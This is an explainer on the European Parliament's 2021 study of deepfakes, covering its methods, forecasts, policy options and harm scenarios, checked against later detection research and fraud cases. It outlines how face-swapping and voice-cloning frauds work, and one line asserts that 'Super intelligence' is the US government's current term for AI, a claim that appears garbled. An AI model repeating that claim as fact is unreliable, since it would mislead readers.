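# "Tackling deepfakes in European policy": the European Parliament's 2021 study, its forecast, its harm scenarios and its policy options

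## What is the study, and how was it made?

A deepfake is video or audio, made or altered with artificial intelligence, in which a person appears to say or do something they never said or did. The word combines "deep learning", a branch of machine learning, with "fake". It dates from 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in and shared the code so that others could make more. Phone apps soon let people with no technical knowledge make simple versions. Fraudsters cloned an executive's voice to obtain a bank transfer, and legislators in several countries began to ask what the law could do.

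*Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, by Mariëtte van Huijstee, Pieter van Boheemen and colleagues, was written for the European Parliament and appeared in July 2021. It describes the technology and its harms, looks five years ahead, and ends with 35 options for policy-makers. The two EU laws most relevant to the study, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), were still drafts at the time. The EU has since adopted both, and the five-year forecast period ended in July 2026.

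### Who asked for it, and who wrote it

The Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology requested the study. The panel dates from 1987 and is known as STOA, short for Science and Technology Options Assessment. STOA (2014) described its job as giving Members and committees independent evidence, with advice from outside experts. The panel consists of Members of the European Parliament. In the term when it commissioned the study, it had a bureau of four and 21 other members, according to Kuljanic and Millar (2019); Filote and Furman's *Linking tech, science & policy* (2024) gives four and 23 for the next term's panel.

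Seven researchers from four institutes wrote the text. Van Huijstee, van Boheemen and Djurre Das came from the Rathenau Instituut in the Netherlands, which coordinated the project. Linda Nierling and Jutta Jahnel came from the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), Murat Karaboga from the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, and Martin Fatun from the Technology Centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences. Linda Kool of the Rathenau Instituut and Joost Gerritsen of the firm Legal Beetle assisted them, and Philip Boucher managed the project at the Parliament's research service.

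The study is not binding. A disclaimer at the front states that the content is "the sole responsibility of its author(s)" and that no opinion in it should be taken as the Parliament's official position. It could influence policy only through its readers, some of whom were about to vote on the relevant laws. Boucher (2021), in *New STOA study on deepfakes and European policy*, noted that the options concerned files then under debate in the Parliament, and a shorter options brief accompanied the full text. The researchers had presented their results to Members by 20 October 2021, the date of KIT's press release *Deepfakes* (2021).

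The project began in 2020 under a narrower title, *Tackling Deepfakes in the new AI Legislative Framework*, which ITAS still uses on its project page. At that stage the framework was a White Paper from the European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws. The final title refers to European policy in general, which suits the study's argument that rules for AI alone will not contain the harm, because much of it depends on how a forgery spreads and who believes it.

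The study is organised around six questions. How good are deepfake techniques, and how might they develop in five years? In what social conditions do they arise? What benefits and harms do they bring? Which laws already apply? Where do those laws fall short? What could policy-makers do about the gaps?

### Reading, forums and nine interviews

Most of the study is based on a review of existing documents. Van Huijstee and colleagues searched four scholarly databases (Scopus, Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore and SSRN) for articles from 2019 to 2021, because the term "deepfake" was so new. They found older work through the reference lists of those articles. They also reviewed 35 reports from public bodies, think tanks and companies, including Europol, NATO, the World Economic Forum and Sensity, a firm that researches deepfakes. For the legal chapters, they reviewed about ten EU instruments, including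 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), copyright law and the voluntary code on disinformation.

The researchers also looked at places where people make and trade deepfakes. They searched YouTube and scanned Reddit forums, the site MrDeepfake, and the communities around DeepFaceLab and Faceswap, two freely available face-swapping programs. They found that many of the deepfakes that aren't pornographic are plainly jokes or criticism. But they don't report how many videos or threads they looked at, so this finding is an impression that nobody could check by repeating the search.

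The team conducted the nine interviews in two rounds. The first six, between 12 and 15 January 2021, covered the technology and its effects on society. The team spoke to Sam Gregory, programme director of the NGO WITNESS; Giorgio Patrini, co-founder and chief scientist of Sensity; Justus Thies, who worked on visual computing at the Technical University of Munich; Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism; Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Ingrid Schneider, a professor at the University of Hamburg. The other three interviews, between 16 March and 30 April, covered regulation. They were with Philipp Amann, head of strategy at Europol's cybercrime centre; Kelsey Farish, a solicitor; and Angelica Fernandez, a doctoral researcher at the University of Luxembourg.

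The Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021, so eight of the nine interviews took place before anyone outside the Commission could consult the official text. One of the prepared questions for the second round was "Do you know if deepfakes are considered in the AI framework?" The study's detailed comments on particular articles of the draft must therefore come more from the authors' own reading than from the interviews.

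The interviews also don't offer much of an independent check on the literature, because the team chose its experts from that literature and several of them had written parts of it. Patrini's company supplied the study's figure for the share of deepfakes that are pornographic. Bateman wrote the report behind much of the study's account of financial harm, and Amann co-wrote a report on the criminal use of AI that the study cites repeatedly. This is a reasonable way to find experts in a young field, but it means that when an interview agrees with a cited report, both sometimes come from the same person. The team interviewed nobody from a large online platform or from a company selling deepfake tools, although both groups figure heavily in the policy options.

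Claes de Vreese of the University of Amsterdam, Laura Smillie of the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's science service) and Bart van der Sloot of Tilburg University then reviewed the draft policy options on 20 and 21 May 2021. The authors revised the options in response to these outside reviews, but describe no similar review of the five-year projection.

### What counts as a deepfake

Van Huijstee and colleagues use "deepfake" only for audio or visual media that seem authentic, feature a person who appears to say or do something they never said or did, and were made with AI techniques.

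The most deliberate restriction in the study's definition is that a deepfake must depict a person. A forged clip of a burning building with nobody in it doesn't count, even if the same software produced it. The authors acknowledge this, and note that Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation preferred to use the word whatever the video showed. The Commission's draft AI Act, on which the study advises, also used a broader definition, which covered imitations of "persons, objects, places or other entities or events".

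Seeming authentic is harder to define, because it depends on who is watching. A video can convince one audience and look absurd to another that knows the person or the context. "Tackling deepfakes in European policy" gives this as one reason why deepfakes may be difficult to define in law. The study also uses the term loosely. It counts as a deepfake the spoof Christmas message that Britain's Channel 4 broadcast in 2020, which showed a fake Queen Elizabeth II performing a TikTok dance. The video was clearly labelled, and probably few viewers thought it was real.

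The study's definition requires AI, so it excludes cruder methods that can do similar damage. In 2019, for example, someone slowed down a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi to make her appear drunk, which takes only ordinary editing software. Researchers call such videos cheap fakes. The authors still cite the Pelosi video when they discuss false political statements, so not every incident in the study meets its definition. They make one explicit exception, for 3D animation, which they discuss briefly because it yields very similar results and because deepfake makers increasingly combine it with deepfake technology.

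The definition doesn't depend on intent or consent, so it covers a studio's adjustments to an actor's lips to match a dubbed line as well as a blackmailer's fabrications. Several of the experts thought the word suggested malice, but the authors use it neutrally, which lets them call the technology "dual-use", meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses.

Early in the research, the team decided that deepfakes in the strict sense would not cover the concerns people were raising about computer-made forgeries. "Synthetic media", the wider class of computer-generated text, images, audio and video, looked too large to yield usable advice on AI legislation, so they settled on three technologies: deepfake video, voice cloning and text synthesis. Voice cloning imitates a particular person's voice, and by 2021 it needed a few minutes of recorded speech or less. The team included text synthesis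 because a convincing imitation also has to match the speaker's style and vocabulary. A language model can learn that style from transcripts and then write new speeches in it. The study's definition of deepfakes includes audio, and therefore cloned speech, but not text on its own, which the study treats mainly as a component of other forgeries.

### The two draft laws in July 2021

The draft AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk and attached heavier duties to the riskier ones. The Commission described four risk levels in its explanatory material, but van Huijstee and colleagues point out that only the top two, prohibited practices and high-risk systems, appeared in the body of the draft.

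| Risk level | What the draft demanded | Where deepfakes came in |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A ban | Possibly some manipulative uses; the wording left this unclear |
| High | Risk assessment, documentation, human oversight, high-quality data | Software that police use to detect deepfakes |
| Limited | Openness towards the people affected | Systems that generate deepfakes |
| Minimal | Nothing | None named |

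The Commission's draft put police software for detecting deepfakes in a stricter class than software for making them, because the Commission was concerned about defendants. If a court relies on a detector that nobody can explain or examine, the accused may not get a fair trial.

The draft also divided responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system and place it on the market, and users, who use it professionally and whom the final law calls deployers. If a company sells a face-swapping program and an advertising agency makes a video with it, the company is the provider and the agency is the user. Under Article 52(3), the agency had to disclose that the video was artificial, but the company did not have to build in a label or even make labelling possible. The disclosure duty had exceptions for law enforcement and for uses necessary for freedom of expression, the arts and the sciences.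 Many of the study's options concern these rules.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) dealt with what happens after someone uploads a deepfake. Until then, the main EU rules came from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which gave online intermediaries no general duty to monitor content but obliged them to remove illegal content once they knew of it. Under the Commission's December 2020 draft of the DSA, companies that moderate users' posts would also have to publish their rules and explain how they enforced them. Platforms would need a system for reporting illegal content, and those above a certain size would also need a way for users to appeal when the platform blocked something. Providers would have to disclose what they had blocked and why. The draft did not settle how to classify content as legal or illegal, which "Tackling deepfakes in European policy" describes as the fundamental difficulty.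 Classification is often the main question for a deepfake, since the same face-swap may be satire in one setting and defamation in another.

### Two kinds of looking ahead

When the project started, ITAS's *Project on dealing with deepfakes* (2020) announced that the researchers would analyse "future application scenarios" and their impacts. The finished study contains two quite different things that fit that description.

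The study includes a projection, about a page long, at the end of its discussion of technical trends. Van Huijstee and colleagues first list what was driving the technology in 2021, such as free datasets, cheap computing power and shared software. They then describe the trends these forces had already produced and extend them over five years, to a world in which deepfake tools are common and misuse is more frequent. This extrapolation assumes that the same forces will keep working in roughly the same direction. It includes no alternative scenarios for slower or faster development and doesn't cover what might break the trend. They express likelihood in words such as "probably" and "moderate to high" rather than in percentages, and they warn in their conclusions that nobody can predict the technology's course precisely.

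The other consists of three short stories, most of them written in the second person. In the first, a journalist's enemies put her face into a pornographic video. In the second, a foreign intelligence service frames health ministers with a false statement, and in the third, a politician is jailed because of a forged recording. For each story the authors identify everyone involved, from the toolmaker to the people who share the file, trace how the damage spreads outwards from the victim, and ask what existing law would do for that victim. The stories carry no dates or probabilities, and they serve more to test the law than to predict events. They can be useful without coming true if they expose a real weakness in the law, while the projection faces the harder test of whether it was accurate.

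The policy options draw on the literature, the interviews and the gaps that the stories expose. The study presents them all "without favouring one over the other" and notes drawbacks where the authors see them. That restraint suits a body that advises politicians of every party, but it leaves Members with 35 unranked suggestions. Jahnel, one of the authors, was more direct in KIT's press release, arguing that regulation has to start with internet platforms and media companies because a fake has to spread before it can sway public opinion.

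## How did it expect deepfakes to develop by 2026, and was it right?

Van Huijstee and colleagues correctly predicted the general direction of the next five years, but they missed the technology that contributed most to the changes. They based their forecast on the software of 2021, when deepfake programs commonly used generative adversarial networks (GANs) and autoencoders. Both techniques work on still images. To alter a video, a program splits it into frames, changes each one separately and rejoins them.

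### GANs, autoencoders and the "cat-and-mouse game"

A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, such as a face. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated images, and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between the two networks. It first adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, then adjusts the generator to raise the discriminator's estimates for generated images.

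Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2014, expressed the contest between the generator G and the discriminator D as a single quantity: the average of log D(x) over real images x, plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z. Training the discriminator raises this quantity, and training the generator lowers it. In the ideal end state, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every image.

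An autoencoder consists of two networks that work together rather than compete. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. A typical face-swapping program trains one encoder on pictures of two people but gives each person a separate decoder. Because the encoder is trained on both people, its numbers come to describe things that vary in both sets of pictures, such as the tilt of the head or an open mouth, while each decoder learns what one person looks like. To swap the faces, the program encodes a frame of the first person and passes the numbers to the second person's decoder. The decoder produces the second person's face with the first person's expression, and the program blends that face into the original frame. More pictures give better results, which is one reason celebrities were the first targets.

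"Tackling deepfakes in European policy" describes a "cat-and-mouse game" between making and detecting deepfakes, an idea that generalises from the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a program learns to forge through feedback from a forgery detector, so better detectors should lead to better forgeries. According to the study, the same researchers often publish on both making and detecting deepfakes, and both activities draw on the same shared libraries of sample fakes.

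This argument is weaker than it looks. Unlike a forensic product, a GAN's discriminator starts untrained and learns alongside its own generator. A commercial detector helps a forger only if the forger can test many images against it or build something like it into the training. The basic face-swapping autoencoder needs no detector.

The contest can also improve detection. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a system from their company, BitMind, that rewards outside participants for supplying new fakes and for submitting detectors that catch them. They measure performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. On fakes from generators absent from an older version's training data, later versions raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for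 images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. These are the company's tests of its own product.

### Five drivers and six trends

The contest with detectors is one of five drivers in the study. Two others made deepfakes easier and cheaper to make. Large labelled collections of faces were free to download, and cloud computing was cheap; Google Colab offered enough free computing to make a short, high-quality deepfake in a few hours. Researchers also published their code, and deepfake makers shared pre-trained models, which let others skip the slow step of training. The remaining two drivers were 5G networks, which would carry better video to and from phones, and the 3D sensors in new phones and tablets, which would give forgers depth data on their targets' faces.

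From these drivers the authors derive six trends:

- Live deepfakes, in which a cloud server alters a video call or broadcast while it is running.
- Marketplaces where people post requests for particular videos.
- Easy tools, from free desktop programs with tutorials to phone apps and chatbots.
- Deepfakes as a service, from companies such as Synthesia and Rephrase, which let marketers personalise a video for each recipient without filming it again.
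- Hybrids of AI and 3D animation.
- Smaller inputs, down to a single picture for a video or a few seconds of speech for a voice.

All six trends were under way when van Huijstee and colleagues wrote, so a forecast based on them was fairly cautious. The evidence for the last trend is weaker than it appears. The paper they cite for it is about talking-head video, not speech, and elsewhere they say a voice clone needs a few minutes of recording.

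### What the projection claims

"Tackling deepfakes in European policy" predicted that within five years the functions of novelty apps would move into mainstream software and become part of everyday social media. It based this on the apps' popularity. FaceApp, which can make a face look older, had over 150 million downloads by mid-2019, and Wombo, which makes faces in photos lip-sync to songs, had over two million in its first two weeks in 2021. The study also predicted that people would more often meet virtual assistants with lifelike human faces. It expected awareness campaigns and platform filters to prevent some harm, but said "advanced actors" would probably still be able to make undetectable forgeries. It predicted that malicious use would remain a high-impact risk and that its likelihood would rise from low to "moderate to high".

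That last claim matters most for policy, but the study doesn't specify how the risk is measured. It could be the chance that a given European becomes a victim in a given year, or the chance that at least one serious incident occurs somewhere in the EU, which is a vastly different number. The study also gives no starting figure, so readers can check only whether the risk moved in the expected direction.

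### Everyday tools, by a different route

The study was most clearly right in its forecast about everyday tools. By August 2025, ChatGPT users could request a photorealistic face in ordinary language. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) made test images this way for *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, using written prompts and no retouching. But the Parliament's study leaves out the technology behind much of the change.

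Van Huijstee and colleagues explain GANs and autoencoders but not diffusion models. Training a diffusion model starts by adding random noise to real pictures in small steps until nothing recognisable is left. A network learns to reverse this by estimating the noise in a noisy picture. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image emerges. If the training pictures have captions, a written description can guide each step. The same approach works for video, as in OpenAI's Sora.

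Political deepfakes surged in volume and accessibility after diffusion models and large language models became popular in 2022, according to Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Fit for Purpose?*. *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* could have anticipated some of this. OpenAI had shown DALL-E, which makes pictures from text, in January 2021, and two of its researchers published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* in May. The study appeared in July, and its search terms included "image synthesis".

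The study comes close to predicting generation from prompts when it says that services from Synthesia and Rephrase make producing a deepfake "as easy as editing text". But that text is a script for a person in an existing video. A diffusion model doesn't need a source video, because the prompt can describe the whole scene.

This omission also weakens the cat-and-mouse argument. The study called forensic algorithms "crucial" to the progress of deepfakes, but a diffusion model in its basic form has no discriminator. One of the biggest advances of the following years therefore did not depend on the feedback loop central to its account.

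### Live fakes, small samples and lifelike assistants

Deepfakes continued to need less source material. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which imitates a voice from a three-second recording. Their VASA-1, presented in April 2024, turns one photograph and a speech recording into a talking face, fast enough for live use. Both were laboratory demonstrations, but also in 2024, Deep-Live-Cam, a free program that needs only one picture of the target, let people swap faces live on a webcam. The forecast was right about what would be possible. How often people use such tools to impersonate someone live is much harder to establish.

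The forecast was less accurate about assistants, which became far more lifelike, but mainly through language and voice. In 2025, Microsoft began testing animated portraits for spoken conversations with its Copilot assistant. This is close to the study's forecast, but a human face still seems to be an optional extra for assistants.

There is little sign that 5G or 3D sensors mattered much. A home computer with a good graphics card can run a live face-swap, and an ordinary broadband connection can carry the call. The fakes that circulate do not need much bandwidth either. In Lin and colleagues' collection of political images and videos from social media, 46.1% of the images were at 720p resolution and 40.5% at 480p. Most of the videos were below 720p, and about three quarters lasted less than a minute.

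None of the five image generators that Guo and colleagues tested requires depth data from a 3D scan of a person. Even GRAM-HD, which represents faces in three dimensions, was trained on flat photographs.

### Do forgeries escape the detectors?

Van Huijstee and colleagues warned that a detector can do well on a standard collection of known deepfakes and badly on new material. Later tests strongly support this warning. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, on social media or through the free checking service TrueMedia. A team of seven labelled the items, tracing them to their original sources where possible, and then ran detectors on them. The table gives the open-source detector and the commercial detector that did best on the new material.

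| Medium | Open-source AUC on its original test data | Open-source AUC on 2024 material | Commercial AUC on 2024 material | Commercial accuracy on 2024 material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 82% |

The items in the collection are probably harder to classify than average, because people tended to submit ones they couldn't judge themselves. The audio figures also somewhat overstate how well commercial tools perform, because when the team couldn't trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

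Much of the failure comes from outdated training data. Two of the open-source video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that looked diffusion-made than on other videos. The gap shrank to 5.4% after Chandra and colleagues retrained them on part of the new collection. Careful tuning helps too. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised the accuracy of a simple open-source approach from 63% in the original test to 81%, almost as high as that of the best commercial image detector.

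The 2021 warning about compression has also held up. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) used recent methods to make more than 500,000 deepfake images. Fewer than half of the detectors it tested scored above an AUC of 0.60, and ordinary JPEG compression could make performance significantly worse.

In September 2025, Lin and colleagues tested commercial tools on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. The most accurate tool was right on 93.5% of the images, but the best result on video was 77.3%. Roughly 82% of the videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have been more accurate than using any of the three commercial video tools. Accuracy is a harsh measure when most of the videos are fake, but the tools also scored no higher than 0.78 on AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of fakes. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored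 0.85. Lin and colleagues suggest that such models benefit from looking things up online.

A platform that scans millions of uploads also has to keep false alarms rare. Miyachi and Uys report that their detector had an AUC of 0.822 on the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* videos, above the best commercial result in the original test. When they set it to flag only 1% of real videos by mistake, it caught 24% of the fakes. At that setting, if 100 of 10,000 uploads were fake, the detector would catch 24 of them and wrongly flag 99 real videos.

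None of these tests proves that undetectable forgeries exist, since a collection of known fakes can't include one that nobody has exposed. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts, who can look for the original recording as well as for flaws in the copy, are right at least 90% of the time. The forecast in "Tackling deepfakes in European policy" is right if "undetectable" means that automatic tools often miss the forgery. In that sense it was too cautious, because the study expected such forgeries from advanced actors, and the tools also miss many of the ordinary fakes on social media.

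### Can viewers tell?

People without help are little better than chance at spotting deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%). Accuracy was 57.3% for video and 62.1% for audio. All three confidence intervals include 50%, so the results do not rule out pure chance. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) covered only still faces, in 36 studies with 13,197 participants. It found a similar accuracy, 56.1%, but concluded that people do perform above chance. Neither study's overall accuracy would be much use to someone deciding whether to trust a picture.

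The averages combine experiments with very different results, though. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 76% of participants' 780 judgements of videos were correct. Participants recognised 72% of the deepfakes, but were just as confident about the fakes as about the real videos, so their confidence did little to indicate when they were wrong.

Newer fakes aren't always harder to spot. Guo and colleagues tested 524 people, each on faces from one of five generators, before giving them any training. On single images, accuracy was about 57% for StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020, but 88–89% for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 75–82% for GPT-5. Faces from the two newer systems often looked too perfect. But the real photographs came from FFHQ, a collection commonly used to train GANs, so the GAN faces may have resembled them more closely. A forger can also make many images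 and keep the most convincing one.

The same experiment partly supports the 2021 hope that awareness would help. After a short video and five practice questions about GPT-5's typical flaws, accuracy on single GPT-5 images rose from 82% to 94%. Five months later, Guo and colleagues retested 342 participants across all the generators and found no significant decline. General training was less reliable. After it, accuracy on single Stable Diffusion images fell from 88% to 81%. Outside an experiment, viewers rarely know which program made a picture, so lessons about one generator's flaws would be hard to apply.

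### Did misuse become more likely?

The available counts all show an increase. Chandra and colleagues cite a report by Sumsub, an identity-verification company, that the number of deepfakes detected in fraud increased fourfold between 2023 and 2024. Sumsub sells protection against such fraud, and the number of detected cases also rises when firms check more often. Most of the fakes in Lin and colleagues' collection of political deepfakes date from 2023 and 2024, but the collection draws mainly on the United States, where the 2024 presidential election would have added cases. Neither source measures the risk to an ordinary European, but both are consistent with the direction of the forecast.

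The starting point of "low likelihood" is more doubtful. It may have been a fair description of political deception or corporate fraud in 2021, but it was already out of date for sexual deepfakes. Van Huijstee and colleagues themselves report that a single Telegram bot had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women by 2020.

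## What harms do its three scenarios describe, and have they occurred?

Van Huijstee and colleagues sort the risks of deepfakes into three categories of harm. Psychological harm includes blackmail, defamation, intimidation and bullying. Financial harm includes fraud, identity theft, share-price manipulation and damage to a brand. Societal harm is a catch-all for manipulated elections and news, false evidence in courts and in science, damage to international relations and a general loss of trust. Some of these harms had happened by 2021, but the study described others, mainly societal ones, only as plausible.

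The study uses a second scheme, "cascading impact", to describe how far the harm spreads. A deepfake depicts a person, so the harm usually starts with an individual. It may then spread to a group or organisation, such as a family or an employer, and finally to society. The word "societal" appears in both this scheme and the categories of harm, which makes the two easy to confuse. The European Science-Media Hub's *Fighting abusive deepfakes* (2021), for example, lists the levels of impact as if they were the categories of harm.

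The cascade might reach society through one well-aimed deepfake or through the combined effect of many small ones. People's knowledge that deepfakes exist can also do damage, even when no deepfake is involved.

### The journalist

In the first scenario, an investigative journalist has written about a corruption scandal involving several politicians. A friend tells her that a pornographic video of her is circulating online. Someone has put her face on another woman's body to discredit her.

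Besides the journalist and her attacker, "Tackling deepfakes in European policy" identifies the company behind the software, the performers in the original film, the studio that owns it, the platform and the users who share the video. The journalist is humiliated, her career is damaged and she may be in danger. Her family may fear for her safety, and her newspaper may lose readers who now doubt her integrity. Such videos also reinforce inequality between women and men and push critics out of public debate.

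The journalist can invoke data protection law and, in most member states, some right over her own image. The performers have similar claims, and the studio can rely on copyright. But only the perpetrator is liable, and the perpetrator is often anonymous. The law relies on the journalist to find the copies, report them and argue for their removal while she is coping with the attack.

The story had a real precedent in the case of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who was targeted with a pornographic deepfake in 2018 and said it was meant to silence her. Politicians face the same kind of abuse. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, reported finding sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

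The study's evidence on the scale of deepfakes consists mostly of percentages. It cites Sensity's estimate that 90–95% of deepfakes were non-consensual pornography, with women the targets in about 90% of cases. An earlier count by the same company, then called Deeptrace, found about 15,000 deepfake videos online in 2019. According to the European Science-Media Hub, 96% were pornographic, and an estimated 99% of the altered pornography used celebrities' faces. Such counts miss images shared privately, and a percentage of videos is a poor guide to the number of victims.

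Surveys give a better idea of that number, and the victims are often children. UNICEF reported in February 2026 that the images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The American child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a report published in 2025, and 6% said they had been victims. Both figures depend on what young people were willing to disclose, and neither measures the risk in the EU, but they suggest that sexual deepfakes are not mainly a problem for actresses. Van Huijstee and colleagues had noticed that private individuals were becoming easier targets, though their story is about a public figure.

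### The bribery call

In another scenario, the reader is a popular politician about to win an election. Political opponents clone the politician's voice to fake a recording in which the politician seems to discuss taking bribes with an unknown caller. After the recording emerges, the police arrest the politician, who is in jail awaiting trial on election day.

The politician loses both liberty and the election, and an acquittal would not reverse the election result. Courts have to check recordings more strictly, or perhaps stop relying on them. If the problem spreads, people may lose confidence in the justice system.

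The legal gap is mainly procedural. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, including a proper chance to contest evidence, and an EU directive gives people under arrest access to the material evidence against them. But neither specifies how a judge should establish that a recording is genuine, which is governed by national rules of evidence. Stricter rules would make cases more expensive, especially civil ones, where each side may have to pay for its own forensic expert.

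Van Huijstee and colleagues say this scenario is "not fictional" and cite *Batiashvili v Georgia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2019. The Georgian authorities had tampered with a recorded telephone call and given it to a television channel, which made a politician look guilty. The court found that they had violated the presumption of innocence. The case shows that officials will doctor a recording for political ends, but it did not involve a deepfake.

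A closer match occurred at a school near Baltimore in January 2024, when a recording circulated in which the principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats and had to leave the school while investigators established that the recording was fake. The harm came as quickly as it did for the politician in the story, although Eiswert kept his freedom. The police charged the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, whom Eiswert had been investigating over suspected misuse of school money. In 2025 Darien accepted a plea deal and a four-month jail sentence.

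Deepfakes have also appeared in court evidence. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice, blurred face and repeated expressions, concluded that the video was a deepfake, and threw out the case in September 2025. The forgery was clumsy, so the outcome is weak evidence of how courts would handle a good one.

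"Tackling deepfakes in European policy" also warns of the opposite problem, that a guilty defendant will dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Legal scholars call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. The prosecution may then have to prove that a recording is authentic before using it. Tesla's lawyers made a similar argument in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, resisting questions about Elon Musk's recorded statements on the grounds that Musk, as a public figure, was often the subject of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and rejected it.

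### Cloned voices and company money

Financial harm is one of the study's three categories of harm, but none of its three scenarios is about fraud against a company. The study does describe a real case, in which a caller used a cloned voice to impersonate the chief executive of a British energy firm and obtained a transfer of "243.000 British pounds" to a Hungarian bank account.

The study gets two details wrong. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the loss was €220,000, or $243,000. ITPro's *Fraudsters use AI voice manipulation to steal £200,000* puts it at about £201,000. The study gives the dollar figure in the wrong currency. It also confuses the people involved. The British chief executive received the call, which mimicked the voice of his boss at the German parent company.

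The claim that the criminals used AI came from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. Its fraud expert believed the criminals had used commercial voice software, and he thought a clone of his own voice sounded real. The claim was an informed guess, because investigators had identified no suspects.

Later cases were far larger. In February 2026 fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, more than 400 times the 2019 loss. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), following the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, reconstructs the fraud. The bank's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent help with an international deal that Intesa supposedly could not handle directly because of technical problems. A caller who seemed to be a lawyer the chairman knew personally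 then offered to act as intermediary. Emails with the account details followed, and the chairman asked the finance director to start the transfers.

Two people familiar with the matter said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice (Reuters, *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026). Banks and authorities recovered roughly €53 million, and about €36 million was still missing in September. Together, these figures are about €6 million less than the total, and Reuters doesn't explain the difference.

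Fraudsters can fake video as well. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that the employee sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

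ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes a US indictment of three men accused of targeting thousands of companies with this kind of fraud and stealing about $129 million. Prosecutors allege that an email from a supposed chief executive would introduce a confidential deal, a call with an AI-cloned voice would confirm it, and a supposed lawyer would explain where to send the money. One defendant allegedly had a handwritten script for the lawyer's part. Extradition requests for all three were pending when the indictment became public in November 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.

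In both cases where the victims' suspicions are on record, ordinary checks exposed the fraud. The British executive refused a second payment because the promised reimbursement hadn't arrived and the latest call came from an Austrian number. Arup's employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office. A company can require such a check before a large transfer, whether or not anyone can recognise a fake voice.

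The study was right about fraud, and probably also right to doubt that fraud would threaten the financial system. It quotes Jon Bateman's conclusion that deepfakes pose no serious threat to global financial stability or to national markets in healthy economies. Even the Fideuram theft equalled only about 0.02% of the €450 billion the bank manages.

### The health ministers

The remaining scenario is set during the COVID-19 pandemic. A foreign intelligence service takes real footage of several European health ministers and alters their faces and voices so that they seem to admit, in a confidential conversation, that they are withholding vaccines. Automated accounts, each with an invented personality, spread the video at irregular intervals to avoid detection, and real users believe it and share it.

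The ministers may lose their careers or face attacks from angry citizens. Tension grows between the EU and the state behind the video. Many people keep distrusting the ministers even after a genuine recording proves the video is false, and confidence in politics falls.

The video would probably count as criminal defamation in most member states, and it misuses the ministers' personal data. But the law fails here because the ministers would first have to identify the perpetrators, and a state that ordered the operation is unlikely to hand them over. An intelligence service would also ignore any duty to label its deepfakes.

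The closest real parallel occurred in March 2022, when hackers placed a video on a Ukrainian broadcaster's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Ukraine's army did not surrender. The video was crude, the government had warned people to expect something like it, and Zelensky quickly answered with a video of his own.

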